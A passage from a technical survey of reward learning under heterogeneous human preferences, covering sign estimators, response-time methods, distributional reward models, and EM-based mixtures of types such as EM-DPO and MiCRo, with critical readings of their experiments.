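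The loss is also hard to minimise. It jumps whenever two options swap places and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no gradient, and minimising it exactly is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues use a smooth S-shaped approximation that they make steeper during training. The more convenient logistic loss can't replace it because that would bring back the pooled estimator.

They tested the method on their 200 digital twins. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle to the true average weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs it ranked differently from the average reward from about 12% to 8%. The twins' tastes weren't symmetric, so the method tolerates at least some departure from its assumption of symmetry. Its advantage grew when they exaggerated the differences between twins.

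The sign estimator also beat an EM algorithm that knew which labels came from the same simulated user. EM improved on the pooled model with two types but did worse with three or five. Each user supplied only five labels, which is little to classify a user by, so this result is weak evidence about panels with more labels per user. The simulation also favours both methods because its labels came from linear reward functions with logistic noise, as both methods assume.

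The ICML 2026 version of Aouad and colleagues' paper adds tests on real human-feedback datasets. In these tests, the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. The tests are more realistic, but nobody knows the true average reward in such data, so they can't directly measure how well the estimator recovers it.

### Where symmetry fails

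In the earlier example, where 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% at −3, the average is −0.2 and the deviations from it are +1.2 and −2.8. The option narrowly wins the vote against an alternative worth zero, so the sign estimator ranks it first. The pooled model makes the same mistake, and more data would only make the sign estimator more likely to make it. The estimator also gets the summarisation example wrong, because the medium summary wins narrowly there too.

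Symmetry therefore excludes the most worrying case for pooling, in which a minority has much more at stake than the majority. The sign estimator corrects well for uneven sampling, and for the discounting of strong preferences when these are balanced on both sides, but it does not help an outvoted minority with strong preferences.

Semiparametric preference optimisation relaxes a different assumption, that the curve relating reward gaps to preference probabilities is logistic. Kallus supposes that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is $\Psi(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the mean reward and $\Psi$ is an unknown increasing curve. One of his methods alternates between fitting the curve to the data and improving the policy given the curve. Another checks whether the policy's implied reward gaps put comparisons in the right order, which doesn't require estimating the curve.

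Kallus tested these methods on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with simulated labels and a separate reward model serving as the true reward. Half the labels came from a logistic curve shifted one way and half from one shifted the other way. With no shift, DPO and the new methods performed similarly. As the shift grew, DPO got worse and the new methods held up better. The experiment was small, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

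The unknown curve has to be the same for every comparison, which works if raters disagree equally about everything. If they agree about arithmetic but are divided about politics, the same average reward difference will produce different win rates in the two areas, so no single curve fits both. Maximum score estimation allows the noise to vary between comparisons, provided its median is always zero.

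### Timing the answers

A developer can learn how strongly people feel without knowing who they are, if strong preferences lead to faster choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, the dominant account of such choices in psychology. In this model, a running total of evidence starts at zero and changes randomly, at an average rate $v$ equal to the rater's reward for option $a$ minus their reward for the other option. The rater picks $a$ if the total reaches a boundary $b$ first, and the other option if it reaches $-b$ first. The probability of choosing $a$ is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if the developer ignores response times.

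Decision times contain information that the choices lack. With $b=1/2$, which gives the usual Bradley–Terry probabilities, the people in the 70/30 example who value the option at −3 take about 35% less time to decide on average than those who value it at +1. A uniform population that valued the option at +0.10 would choose it just as often as this mixed population but take about 20% longer on average.

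Echenique and colleagues derive a weight $w_b(t)$ for each response time $t$ and give it a positive sign if the rater chose $a$ and a negative sign otherwise. The expected value of this signed weight is exactly that rater's reward difference. Averaging the signed weights over all raters gives the average reward difference, even if tastes are asymmetric and each person answers only once. The fastest answers can be used to estimate the boundary. With enough data, this method therefore finds the option with the highest average reward.

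In their test on real people, 98 participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate came within about 4° of the average of the individually fitted weights, while the pooled estimate was between 6° and 7° away. This is a fairly easy case, because the pooled estimate was already good and there were only two weights to learn.

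The method assumes that all raters share the same boundary. A cautious rater who needs more evidence before choosing would break this assumption. Chatbot responses add a practical difficulty because raters may spend most of their time reading them. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems, but the method can't yet be applied to standard preference datasets because they don't record response times.

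### Two labels from the same person

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* corrects DPO using pairs of labels that come from the same rater. It doesn't need to know anything else about the rater. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward difference for type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ the average difference. Expanding the logistic curve around the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

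Standard DPO keeps only the first term. The curve bends downwards above zero and upwards below it, so disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%. DPO then treats the two responses in a divisive pair as nearly equal. The second term, which the paper calls a first-order correction, compensates for this.

Estimating the variance requires linked labels from the same rater. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ on two separate occasions, and $J_2$ the probability that they prefer $a$ the first time and $b$ the second. Then $J_1+J_2$ is the ordinary win rate, and $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of the win rate across types. Dividing this variance by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ gives approximately the variance of the reward differences.

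Raters don't have to answer the same question twice. The developer can train a model to predict a rater's answers to any two comparisons jointly, then enter the same comparison in both places. But this relies on the model being accurate for repeated questions, which may not appear in its training data.

In a simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle, three equally common types preferred responses ten steps apart. The average reward favoured the responses that the two outer types liked best, but DPO favoured those in the middle. The corrected version shifted towards the outer responses. Making the correction stronger than the theory prescribes helped further, which suggests that two terms of the expansion understate the effect of large disagreements.

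Variance measures how far apart people are, but not which side feels more strongly. In the 70/30 example, the correction at its theoretical strength raises the option's fitted reward from +0.10 to about +0.17, further from the true value of −0.2. So two linked labels can show that a population is divided and still lead to a worse estimate of its average reward.

### Learning only from unanimous answers

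The same paper shows that a direct method can recover the best policy exactly if the developer has much richer data. Suppose there are $K$ equally common types and a member of each type labels every comparison. The probability that all of them choose $a$, divided by the probability that all of them choose $b$, is

$$\prod_{u=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\prod_{u=1}^{K}e^{\Delta_u}=e^{K\bar\Delta}$$

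Among unanimous answers, the choice between $a$ and $b$ therefore follows a Bradley–Terry model whose reward difference is $K$ times the average reward difference. If developers keep only the unanimous comparisons and multiply DPO's reward difference by $K$, their estimate of the optimal policy is consistent, meaning it converges to the optimal policy as the data grows.

This works even for the 70/30 population. Suppose a panel has seven people who value the option at +1 and three who value it at −3, and each person is treated as a type. Their rewards sum to −2, so unanimous panels reject the option $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as often as they accept it. This gives the correct average of −0.2 per person. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

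The paper proves that any consistent loss has to discard every panel whose raters disagree. This holds if there are more than three types, the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss depends on the responses only through the new and starting policies.

To see why, we can consider one comparison at a time, assuming the loss is consistent. When the fitted reward difference equals the true average, the loss's slope must average to zero over all possible panels of answers, for every population with that average. If we raise one type's reward difference and lower another's by the same amount, the average stays the same, and so does the ratio between the probabilities of the two unanimous outcomes. But the relative probabilities of the split outcomes change, since a panel in which only the first type chooses $a$ becomes more likely relative to one in which only the second type does.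 If the loss had a nonzero slope for any split outcome, some shift of this kind would make the average slope nonzero and push the estimate away from the correct average. The slope must therefore be zero for all split outcomes, so they can't influence the fit.

The researchers tested the unanimous loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a relabelled version of Anthropic HH, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. For each pair, though, they drew new answers from the three types until all of them agreed, so the comparison shows the benefit of unanimous labels but doesn't account for the data the method would normally discard.

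As a more practical alternative, they suggest that developers who can identify types train a reward model for each type, average the models, and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. This method is consistent and uses all the labels, but it requires knowing the types and gives up on correcting a single model.

### A distribution of rewards for each response

Distributional preference learning keeps one model but has it output a range of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions. The mean-and-variance version describes the rewards of $a$ across hidden contexts as a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

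$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can then explain an even split either by similar means or by large variances. The categorical version sets up $n$ evenly spaced reward levels and estimates the probability $p_i(a)$ that response $a$ has level $i$. Its loss is

$$-\log\Big[\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)\Big]$$

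which is the negative log probability that a reward drawn for $a$ beats one drawn for $b$, counting ties as half.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a dataset, they compare the variation between responses with the variation within them:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[s(a)^2]}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means that the response alone determines the reward. In 2023 they calculated it for the two halves of Anthropic HH and for the whole dataset:

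| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict between the two standards without explicit information about it. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 indicates two mixed standards in one version and a single standard in the other, so $r^2$ is useful for comparing datasets under the same model but not as an absolute measure of disagreement. Ordinary inconsistency also lowers $r^2$, so a low value doesn't establish that people differ in lasting ways.

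A developer can use the distribution cautiously by scoring each response at a low quantile instead of the mean. A response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another then gets a low score. The 2023 experiments used the 0.01 quantile, which is close to the worst case:

| Model trained on both halves | Unsafe response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pooled model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
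| Mean-and-variance, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The safety improvement came from the cautious scoring rule rather than from learning a distribution, since both versions did worse than the standard model when scored at the mean. The cautious rule no longer uses the average reward, and it gives whoever dislikes a response most something close to a veto. That may be sensible for dangerous requests but would be a strange way to choose between writing styles.

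The mean-and-variance model also shares a limitation with the sign estimator. It predicts a win rate above 50% exactly when $\mu(a)>\mu(b)$, so if it fits the data, it assigns the higher mean to the option the majority prefers. In the 70/30 example, it would again rank the majority's option higher.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the mean-and-variance model on newer language models from the Llama-3 series, using four datasets with several labels per comparison. It performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, for instance, its accuracy on the RewardBench test was 73.2%, against 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On HelpSteer3 it scored slightly lower, 78.7% against 79.4%.

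They attribute this to a lack of identification. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. But this can't be the whole explanation, because such rescaling changes neither $r^2$ nor the ranking of responses at any quantile. They also found that the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model didn't separate quality from disagreement well.

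Their solution adds two coarse labels per response, recording whether its reward exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores corresponding to the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

For example, if 84% of judgments put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both about 1. With these extra labels, the model trained on MultiPref rose to between 78% and 82% accuracy on RewardBench. Scoring at lower quantiles also helped the model pick the best of several responses, as judged by a separate reward model.

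These gains are substantial, but it isn't clear that they come from modelling disagreement better. The researchers made the extra labels by applying thresholds to a single score for each response, taken from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. The labels do contain information about quality that the Bradley–Terry models did not receive, which could explain much of the difference.

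### A set of reward functions without labels for the groups

Giving each response its own distribution has another drawback when people judge sequences. Suppose a bus can visit two of three stops. One group values the first two stops at 1 each and the third at 0, and an equally large group values only the third, at 1. Every stop has the same distribution of rewards, half 0 and half 1. But visiting the first two stops gives one group a total of 2 and the other 0, while visiting the last two gives each group 1. A model that stores a separate distribution for each stop can't distinguish these routes, because it doesn't record that the same people like the first two stops.

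In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) use this problem to argue for learning a set of complete reward functions or policies. Their method starts with random candidates and shuffles the recorded preferences. It goes through the preferences one at a time, keeping only the candidates that order the pair correctly, or every remaining candidate if none do. It stops when one candidate remains or the preferences run out. Repeating this process with new shuffles produces a varied set of candidates, which the method changes randomly before selecting again. A minority's preferences come first in some shuffles, so candidates that suit the minority can survive.

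The theory behind this assumes that people choose without noise. In that case, each group's best policy is Pareto optimal for the recorded preferences, which roughly means that no alternative satisfies all the same preferences and more. But a Pareto-optimal candidate isn't necessarily any group's best policy, since it may combine preferences from several groups and represent none of them. With noisy raters, the method can also keep a candidate because it reproduces a rater's mistake.

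Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied the method to the final layer of a reward model trained on both halves of Anthropic HH. Averaging the resulting set of reward functions reduced the rate of preferring unsafe responses to 17.6%, with 66.1% accuracy on helpfulness. Scoring at the 10th percentile of the set reduced that rate to 15.0%, close to the 13.4% of the cautious categorical model. The method doesn't require the number of groups to be specified, but it doesn't estimate how common each group is, so averaging the reward functions it finds doesn't generally give the population's average reward.

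## A fixed number of types, estimated by expectation–maximisation

A mixture model with a fixed number of types, $K$, estimates a reward function for each type and how common each type is. Its main advantage over fitting a separate reward function to each person is that it pools data from people of the same type. If 1,500 raters label 32 comparisons each, a reward function for one rater is fitted to 32 labels, while a reward function for one of four equally common types is fitted to 12,000.

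Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuum. They defend types as an approximation that is standard in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems, is easier to interpret, and helps when data are limited. A larger $K$ makes the approximation finer but leaves less data for each type.

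### Guessing types and refitting rewards

If an analyst knew everyone's type, the problem would split into $K$ ordinary reward-learning problems. Expectation–maximisation (EM) replaces the missing types with probabilities. It starts from a guess at each type's share and reward function, then alternates between two steps.

The E-step calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type. Write $P_k(i)=\prod_t \pi_k(a_{it}|s_{it})$ for the probability of person $i$'s choices under type $k$. Bayes' rule then gives

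$$q_{ik}=\frac{\alpha_k P_k(i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\alpha_l P_l(i)}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share. Suppose there are two equally common types, and someone makes three choices that have probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under type A and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 under type B. All three together have probability 0.336 under A and 0.06 under B, so the probability that this person is type A is

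$$\frac{0.5\times0.336}{0.5\times0.336+0.5\times0.06}\approx0.85$$

The first choice provides most of the evidence, since type A is 2.7 times as likely as type B to make it. For the third choice the ratio is only 1.2, and a choice that both types make equally often would provide no evidence. The result also depends on each type's share of the population. If only a tenth of the population were type A, the same three choices would give type A a probability of 0.38.

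The M-step treats these probabilities as weights and chooses the shares and reward functions that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{ik}\big[\log\alpha_k+\log P_k(i)\big]$$

The shares and the rewards appear in different terms, so EM can update them separately. The new share of type $k$ is the average of $q_{ik}$ over all $N$ people. The new reward function for type $k$ maximises $\sum_i q_{ik}\log P_k(i)$, which is ordinary maximum likelihood with each person's data weighted by the probability that they belong to the type. The data from the person in the example get weight 0.85 in the estimate of type A's rewards and 0.15 in the estimate of type B's.

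These are the right weights because of how the mixture likelihood $L$ responds to a change in one type's reward parameters $\theta_k$:

$$\frac{\partial\log L}{\partial\theta_k}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{ik}\,\frac{\partial\log P_k(i)}{\partial\theta_k}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the weighted problem, so when all the weighted problems are at a stationary point, the full likelihood is too. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, even if the M-step improves the rewards without fully optimising them. But the solution EM reaches may not be the best one overall.

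### Demonstrators with different aims

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, brought EM to inverse reinforcement learning. They assign types to trajectories instead of people, because the same driver might drive carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. An analyst who thinks that each demonstrator's aims stay the same would instead multiply the probabilities of all that person's trajectories under each type in the E-step.

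The M-step requires an IRL method that accepts weighted trajectories. The method devised for this step starts with a guess at the reward weights, calculates the value of each action, and converts the values into a softmax policy. It then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to make the recorded actions more probable. The value of a future state is a softmax-weighted average of its action values instead of their maximum, which keeps the likelihood differentiable.

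Their first test of the full algorithm used a small grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles and another ignored them. Given 12 unlabelled trajectories, EM grouped the clear ones correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between types. After one round, for example, a path that either expert might have taken had a 30% probability of coming from the expert who avoided puddles. The researchers had set $K$ to 5, and EM returned two distinct policies and three duplicates, so overestimating $K$ did no harm in this test.

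The second test was a driving simulator with a three-lane highway and an off-road lane on each side. One person imitated four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Going off-road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids collisions | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids collisions | Doesn't mind |
| Demolition | Hits every car | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every car | Doesn't mind |

The reward features covered speed, collisions and off-road visits. EM ran for 10 rounds with $K=6$, and then the system had to drive for someone whose style it inferred from a new trajectory. If $q_k$ is the probability that the new driver is type $k$, the system maximises the merged reward

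$$r'(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,r_k(s,a)$$

A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the best policy for $r'$ also has the highest expected reward given the uncertainty about the driver's type. The system can therefore act sensibly without deciding which type the driver is. However, that policy depends on the scale of the inferred rewards, since doubling $r_k$ doubles type $k$'s influence.

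The new trajectory came from the Student style. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that EM did much better than both a learner that used only the new trajectory and one that pooled every trajectory as if a single expert had produced them all. The first comparison is more useful because it shows that data from people with other aims can speed up learning about a new person. However, one person acted out all four styles in exaggerated form, and real drivers are probably much harder to tell apart.

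Recent work has applied the same idea to students and patients, on whom researchers usually can't test a policy. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, uses energy-based distribution matching inside EM. This method fits a policy whose states and actions have the same distribution as the demonstrations, without a simulator or a model of how actions change the state. It also lets EM handle more than 140 continuous features, while an earlier EM method for the same kind of problem used 17 discrete ones.

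The student data come from a tutoring program for probability, in which students decide whether to solve a problem alone, work through it with the tutor or study a worked example. Some students want to learn as much as possible and others want to finish quickly. With as few as 24 demonstrations from successful students, the method predicted students' decisions better than four other imitation methods and two deep reinforcement learning methods. Islam also tested it on three clinical datasets. Better prediction is good evidence that one reward function was too restrictive for the students, but weaker evidence that the types are real kinds of student, because with 24 demonstrations each type can be estimated from only a few people.

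### A language model for each type

EM-DPO, the algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues propose, applies EM to direct preference optimisation. It keeps one policy $\pi_k$ for each type, and all of them start as copies of the same language model $\pi_0$. Suppose a rater sees a prompt $x$ with a set of responses $C$ and picks $y$. Under type $k$, the probability of this choice is

$$P_k(y\,|\,x,C)=\frac{\exp\{\lambda\log[\pi_k(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)]\}}{\sum_{y'\in C}\exp\{\lambda\log[\pi_k(y'|x)/\pi_0(y'|x)]\}}$$

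where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With two responses this is the usual DPO formula, but $C$ can contain three or more. If rater $i$ chose $y_{ij}$ from $C_{ij}$ on prompt $x_{ij}$, the updates are

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\alpha_k\prod_j P_k(y_{ij}|x_{ij},C_{ij})}{\sum_l\alpha_l\prod_j P_l(y_{ij}|x_{ij},C_{ij})},\qquad \alpha_k\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_i q_{ik}$$

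$$\pi_k\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi_k}\sum_i q_{ik}\sum_j\log P_k(y_{ij}|x_{ij},C_{ij})$$

The last line is DPO with weighted data, so developers can reuse most of their training code. However, they must store $K$ policies, and computation grows at least in proportion to $K$.

The E-step formula assumes that a rater's type doesn't affect which prompts they see. This is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts at random. It would fail for ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts. What they ask about is evidence of their type, and the formula leaves that evidence out.

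The first experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national polls. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters, 15% of them from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. They sampled each rater's answers to 32 questions from that country's poll results and paired each answer with a random alternative as the rejected one. EM-DPO then trained four policies from Mistral 7B, a small language model, on data from 1,500 raters without country labels.

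There were three baselines. One trained a separate DPO policy for each country using the true labels. Another grouped raters by K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, based on the texts they preferred, and then ran DPO on each group. The last was a single DPO policy for everyone. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly:

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Mean |
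|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 73.5 |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Single DPO policy | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 73.0 |

EM-DPO's average accuracy is only half a point above the single policy's, and it is less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Even using the true labels adds just one point, so there was little to gain from separating these countries. Britain, the smallest group, benefits most.

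EM-DPO looks much better on reward margins, the average gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Its margins range from 0.85 to 1.62, compared with 0.61 to 1.19 for the single policy, and exceed those of the true-label policies in every country. But a policy can increase its margin by becoming more confident about pairs it already orders correctly. The researchers also scored each country using whichever policy had the highest margin on that country's test data, which gave EM-DPO four attempts and the single policy one. They suggest that EM-DPO beat the true labels by finding structure within countries, which is doubtful because all simulated raters from a country drew their answers from the same distribution and so had no lasting differences.

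The second experiment was deliberately harder. Simulated raters had one of three personalities and chose the phrase that suited them best. Two of the personalities, with 30% of the raters each, had exactly opposite rewards. Each rater made a single choice, from either two phrases or three. Accuracy, again in per cent, was as follows:

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
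|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| K-means, three phrases | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| K-means, two phrases | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| Single DPO policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

With two phrases to choose from, EM-DPO performed close to chance for the opposed personalities, whose choices cancel out in anonymous pairs. Adding a third phrase helped both groups, but EM-DPO still achieved only part of the gain possible with true labels, and the single policy remained the best unlabelled method for the third personality. One choice per rater, whether from two phrases or three, gives the E-step very little information about the rater's type.

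In both experiments, the K-means baseline used two groups, while EM-DPO used four types and took its starting assignments from K-means. These differences make the comparison less clear, and some of EM-DPO's advantage may come from having more policies to choose from.

### Types that vary with the prompt

A rater who wants brevity from a coding assistant may want detail from a history tutor. *MiCRo*, with its prompt-dependent shares, allows for this. Its loss for a comparison in which a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

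$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,b)\big)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the share of type $k$ on prompt $x$, which a small network called a router predicts. An extra term pushes the shares towards equality so that one type doesn't take over. The $K$ reward functions are simple linear layers on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. Training uses gradient descent without a separate E-step, but the gradient still weights each comparison by the probability that it belongs to each type.

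The learned types have a clear meaning. The researchers trained ten reward functions on RPR, a dataset in which each label follows one of nine criteria, without telling the model which criterion applied. One reward function reached 100% accuracy on clarity and 33% on creativity, while another reached 28% on clarity and 90% on creativity. These types are standards of judgment, and the experiment gives no evidence that they correspond to groups of people.

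Choosing the best of the ten reward functions for each criterion gives an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. In use, though, the system has to decide which reward function applies. The researchers added a description of the user's criterion to the prompt and retrained the router on 50 examples per criterion. Accuracy was then 82.2%, so having to infer the right reward function lowered it by about ten points. A mixture with fixed shares, as in the earlier method MaxMin-RLHF, reached 78.4%.

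The single model's poor score is partly due to the training data, which mixed labels from different criteria and left out pairs on which all the criteria agreed. After training on a broad collection of 700,000 ordinary comparisons instead, the single model scored 80.0% on RPR and *MiCRo* scored 81.1%. Prompt-dependent types therefore help a great deal when the criteria in the data conflict sharply, but only a little on the kind of data developers usually have.

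### Good fits with the wrong types

EM climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one. The usual remedy is to run it from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This may not be enough, because Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that solutions with almost the same likelihood can differ greatly in how well they recover the types.

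They propose a better starting point for EM. They first cluster the trajectories by applying K-means to their feature counts. The sizes of the groups provide the initial shares, and an ordinary IRL fit to each group provides the initial rewards. A variant that needs less computation uses each group's average feature counts as the initial reward weights instead. EM then runs as usual. They prove that if the types are well separated in feature space and the clustering is mostly right, this variant starts close to a point where EM would stop.

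To test this, they built 100 random grid worlds in which simulated agents preferred to cross one of three kinds of terrain. Each world supplied 100 demonstrations. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the supervised method knew the true types:

| Starting point | EM rounds | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
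| K-means, then average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| K-means, then IRL | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Supervised | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The random start was only 2% worse by likelihood, a difference well within the margin of error, but its clustering error was about four times that of the best method. An analyst with real data sees the likelihood and not the clustering error. (These are averages over different worlds, so within one world the likelihood might still help to pick out the better solution.)

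The benefits were smaller on real data. In GPS records of taxi trips in Porto, the IRL version reduced training from 198 minutes to 68, but the likelihood was about the same as with random starts and the reward functions were mostly similar. The less computationally demanding version saved no time, which Snoswell and colleagues attribute to poorly separated types. Between 85% and 90% of drivers shared a preference for roads with higher speed limits, and the remaining reward functions favoured other areas or kinds of road. It is hard to know whether a type that favours the eastern suburbs reflects drivers' preferences or just the trips that passengers requested.

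Clustering by features groups people by what they did, which doesn't always reflect what they wanted. Two drivers with the same preferences will have different feature counts if they start in different parts of the city. EM can correct such mistakes later, since its E-step compares each action with the alternatives available at the time, but it may not recover from a very bad initial guess. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest basing that guess on raters' demographics or a language model's judgment instead. Neither has to be very accurate, because EM only needs to start near the right peak.

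### Sorting people or weighting them

Some methods simplify the E-step by assigning each person entirely to their most likely type. This hard assignment saves computation, because each person's data enter only one of the $K$ fits, but it exaggerates the differences between types.

Suppose two equally common types choose an option with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each person chooses once. Hard assignment puts everyone who chose the option into one type and everyone else into the other, so it estimates the probabilities as 1 and 0. EM with soft weights stays at 0.7 and 0.3 if it starts there. With five choices per person, hard assignment by majority choice is much more accurate, giving estimates of about 0.75 and 0.25. Hard assignment is therefore a reasonable shortcut for data with many choices per person, but a poor one when raters give only a few labels each.

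Hard clustering can still be useful for initialising EM. Snoswell and colleagues found that starting from K-means generally gave better results than starting from a soft Gaussian mixture, even when random movements made the types overlap. They suspect this was because K-means misclassified fewer demonstrations. The EM rounds that followed used soft weights in both cases.

*MiCRo* falls between the two approaches. When it retrains the router, it multiplies each type's current weight by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that type $k$ gives to the recorded label, and rescales the weights to add up to one. With $\tau=1$ this is exactly the E-step. *MiCRo* sets $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, so nearly all the weight goes to whichever type best predicts that one label. Training the router on many such targets smooths out some of the noise.

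### How many types to use

The maximised likelihood can't settle the number of types, because adding a type never makes the best possible fit worse. One common solution is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which chooses the $K$ that minimises

$$-2\log L+m\log n$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. Another is cross-validation, which tests how well each $K$ predicts data left out of the fit. For a panel, it makes sense to leave out some of each person's choices, since the aim is to learn whether knowing someone's type helps to predict what they do next.

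Chidambaram and colleagues used a validation set with extensive data from each group. Reward margins in both datasets peaked at $K=4$ or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. Four matches the number of countries in the polling data, but the personality data had only three true types. Their procedure also requires a validation set that covers every group, which is hard to guarantee when the groups are unknown.

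Using too many types is sometimes harmless. In the puddle grid, it only produced duplicate types. In *MiCRo*, five types were too few for RPR's nine criteria, but having more types than necessary barely affected the best accuracy on each criterion. However, the router then needed more labelled examples to learn which type to use, and *MiCRo* recommends removing types whose predictions are highly correlated.

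Relying on this is risky. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment with digital twins, EM beat the pooled model with $K=2$ but got worse with $K=3$ and $K=5$. Aouad and colleagues suggest that dividing the users left too little data for each type, or that EM settled on a spurious solution. Each additional type added 2,880 weights to estimate. A redundant type doesn't affect a score based on the best type for each criterion, but errors in any type's rewards can affect an estimate of the population average.

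The users were also very hard to classify. On a typical question, two twins differed by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of preferring a given response. If one type chooses a response 55% of the time and another 45%, then even when all five of a user's labels point to the first type, the probability that the user belongs to it rises only from 50% to 73%. With so little information about each user, the data may support at most two types, even if there are more kinds of people.

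In grid worlds, Snoswell and colleagues found that clustering error was lowest at the true number of types and that the lost reward stopped falling there. Both measures require knowing the true types. For the taxi data, where the true types were unknown, they estimated $K$ at about three using a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance.

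## Letting the data set the number of types

Some researchers infer the number of types together with the reward functions, instead of fitting the model for several values of $K$ and comparing the results. They usually use a Dirichlet process, a prior over mixtures with infinitely many potential types. A finite dataset can contain demonstrations from only finitely many of them, and the analyst infers how many.

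### The seating rule

The Dirichlet process is easiest to understand as a rule for assigning demonstrations to types one at a time. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, because it resembles customers choosing tables. Each newcomer tends to join the fuller tables but sometimes starts a new one. If $n$ demonstrations already have types, and $n_k$ of them belong to type $k$, the next one follows

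$$P(\text{join type }k)=\frac{n_k}{n+\kappa},\qquad P(\text{start a new type})=\frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}$$

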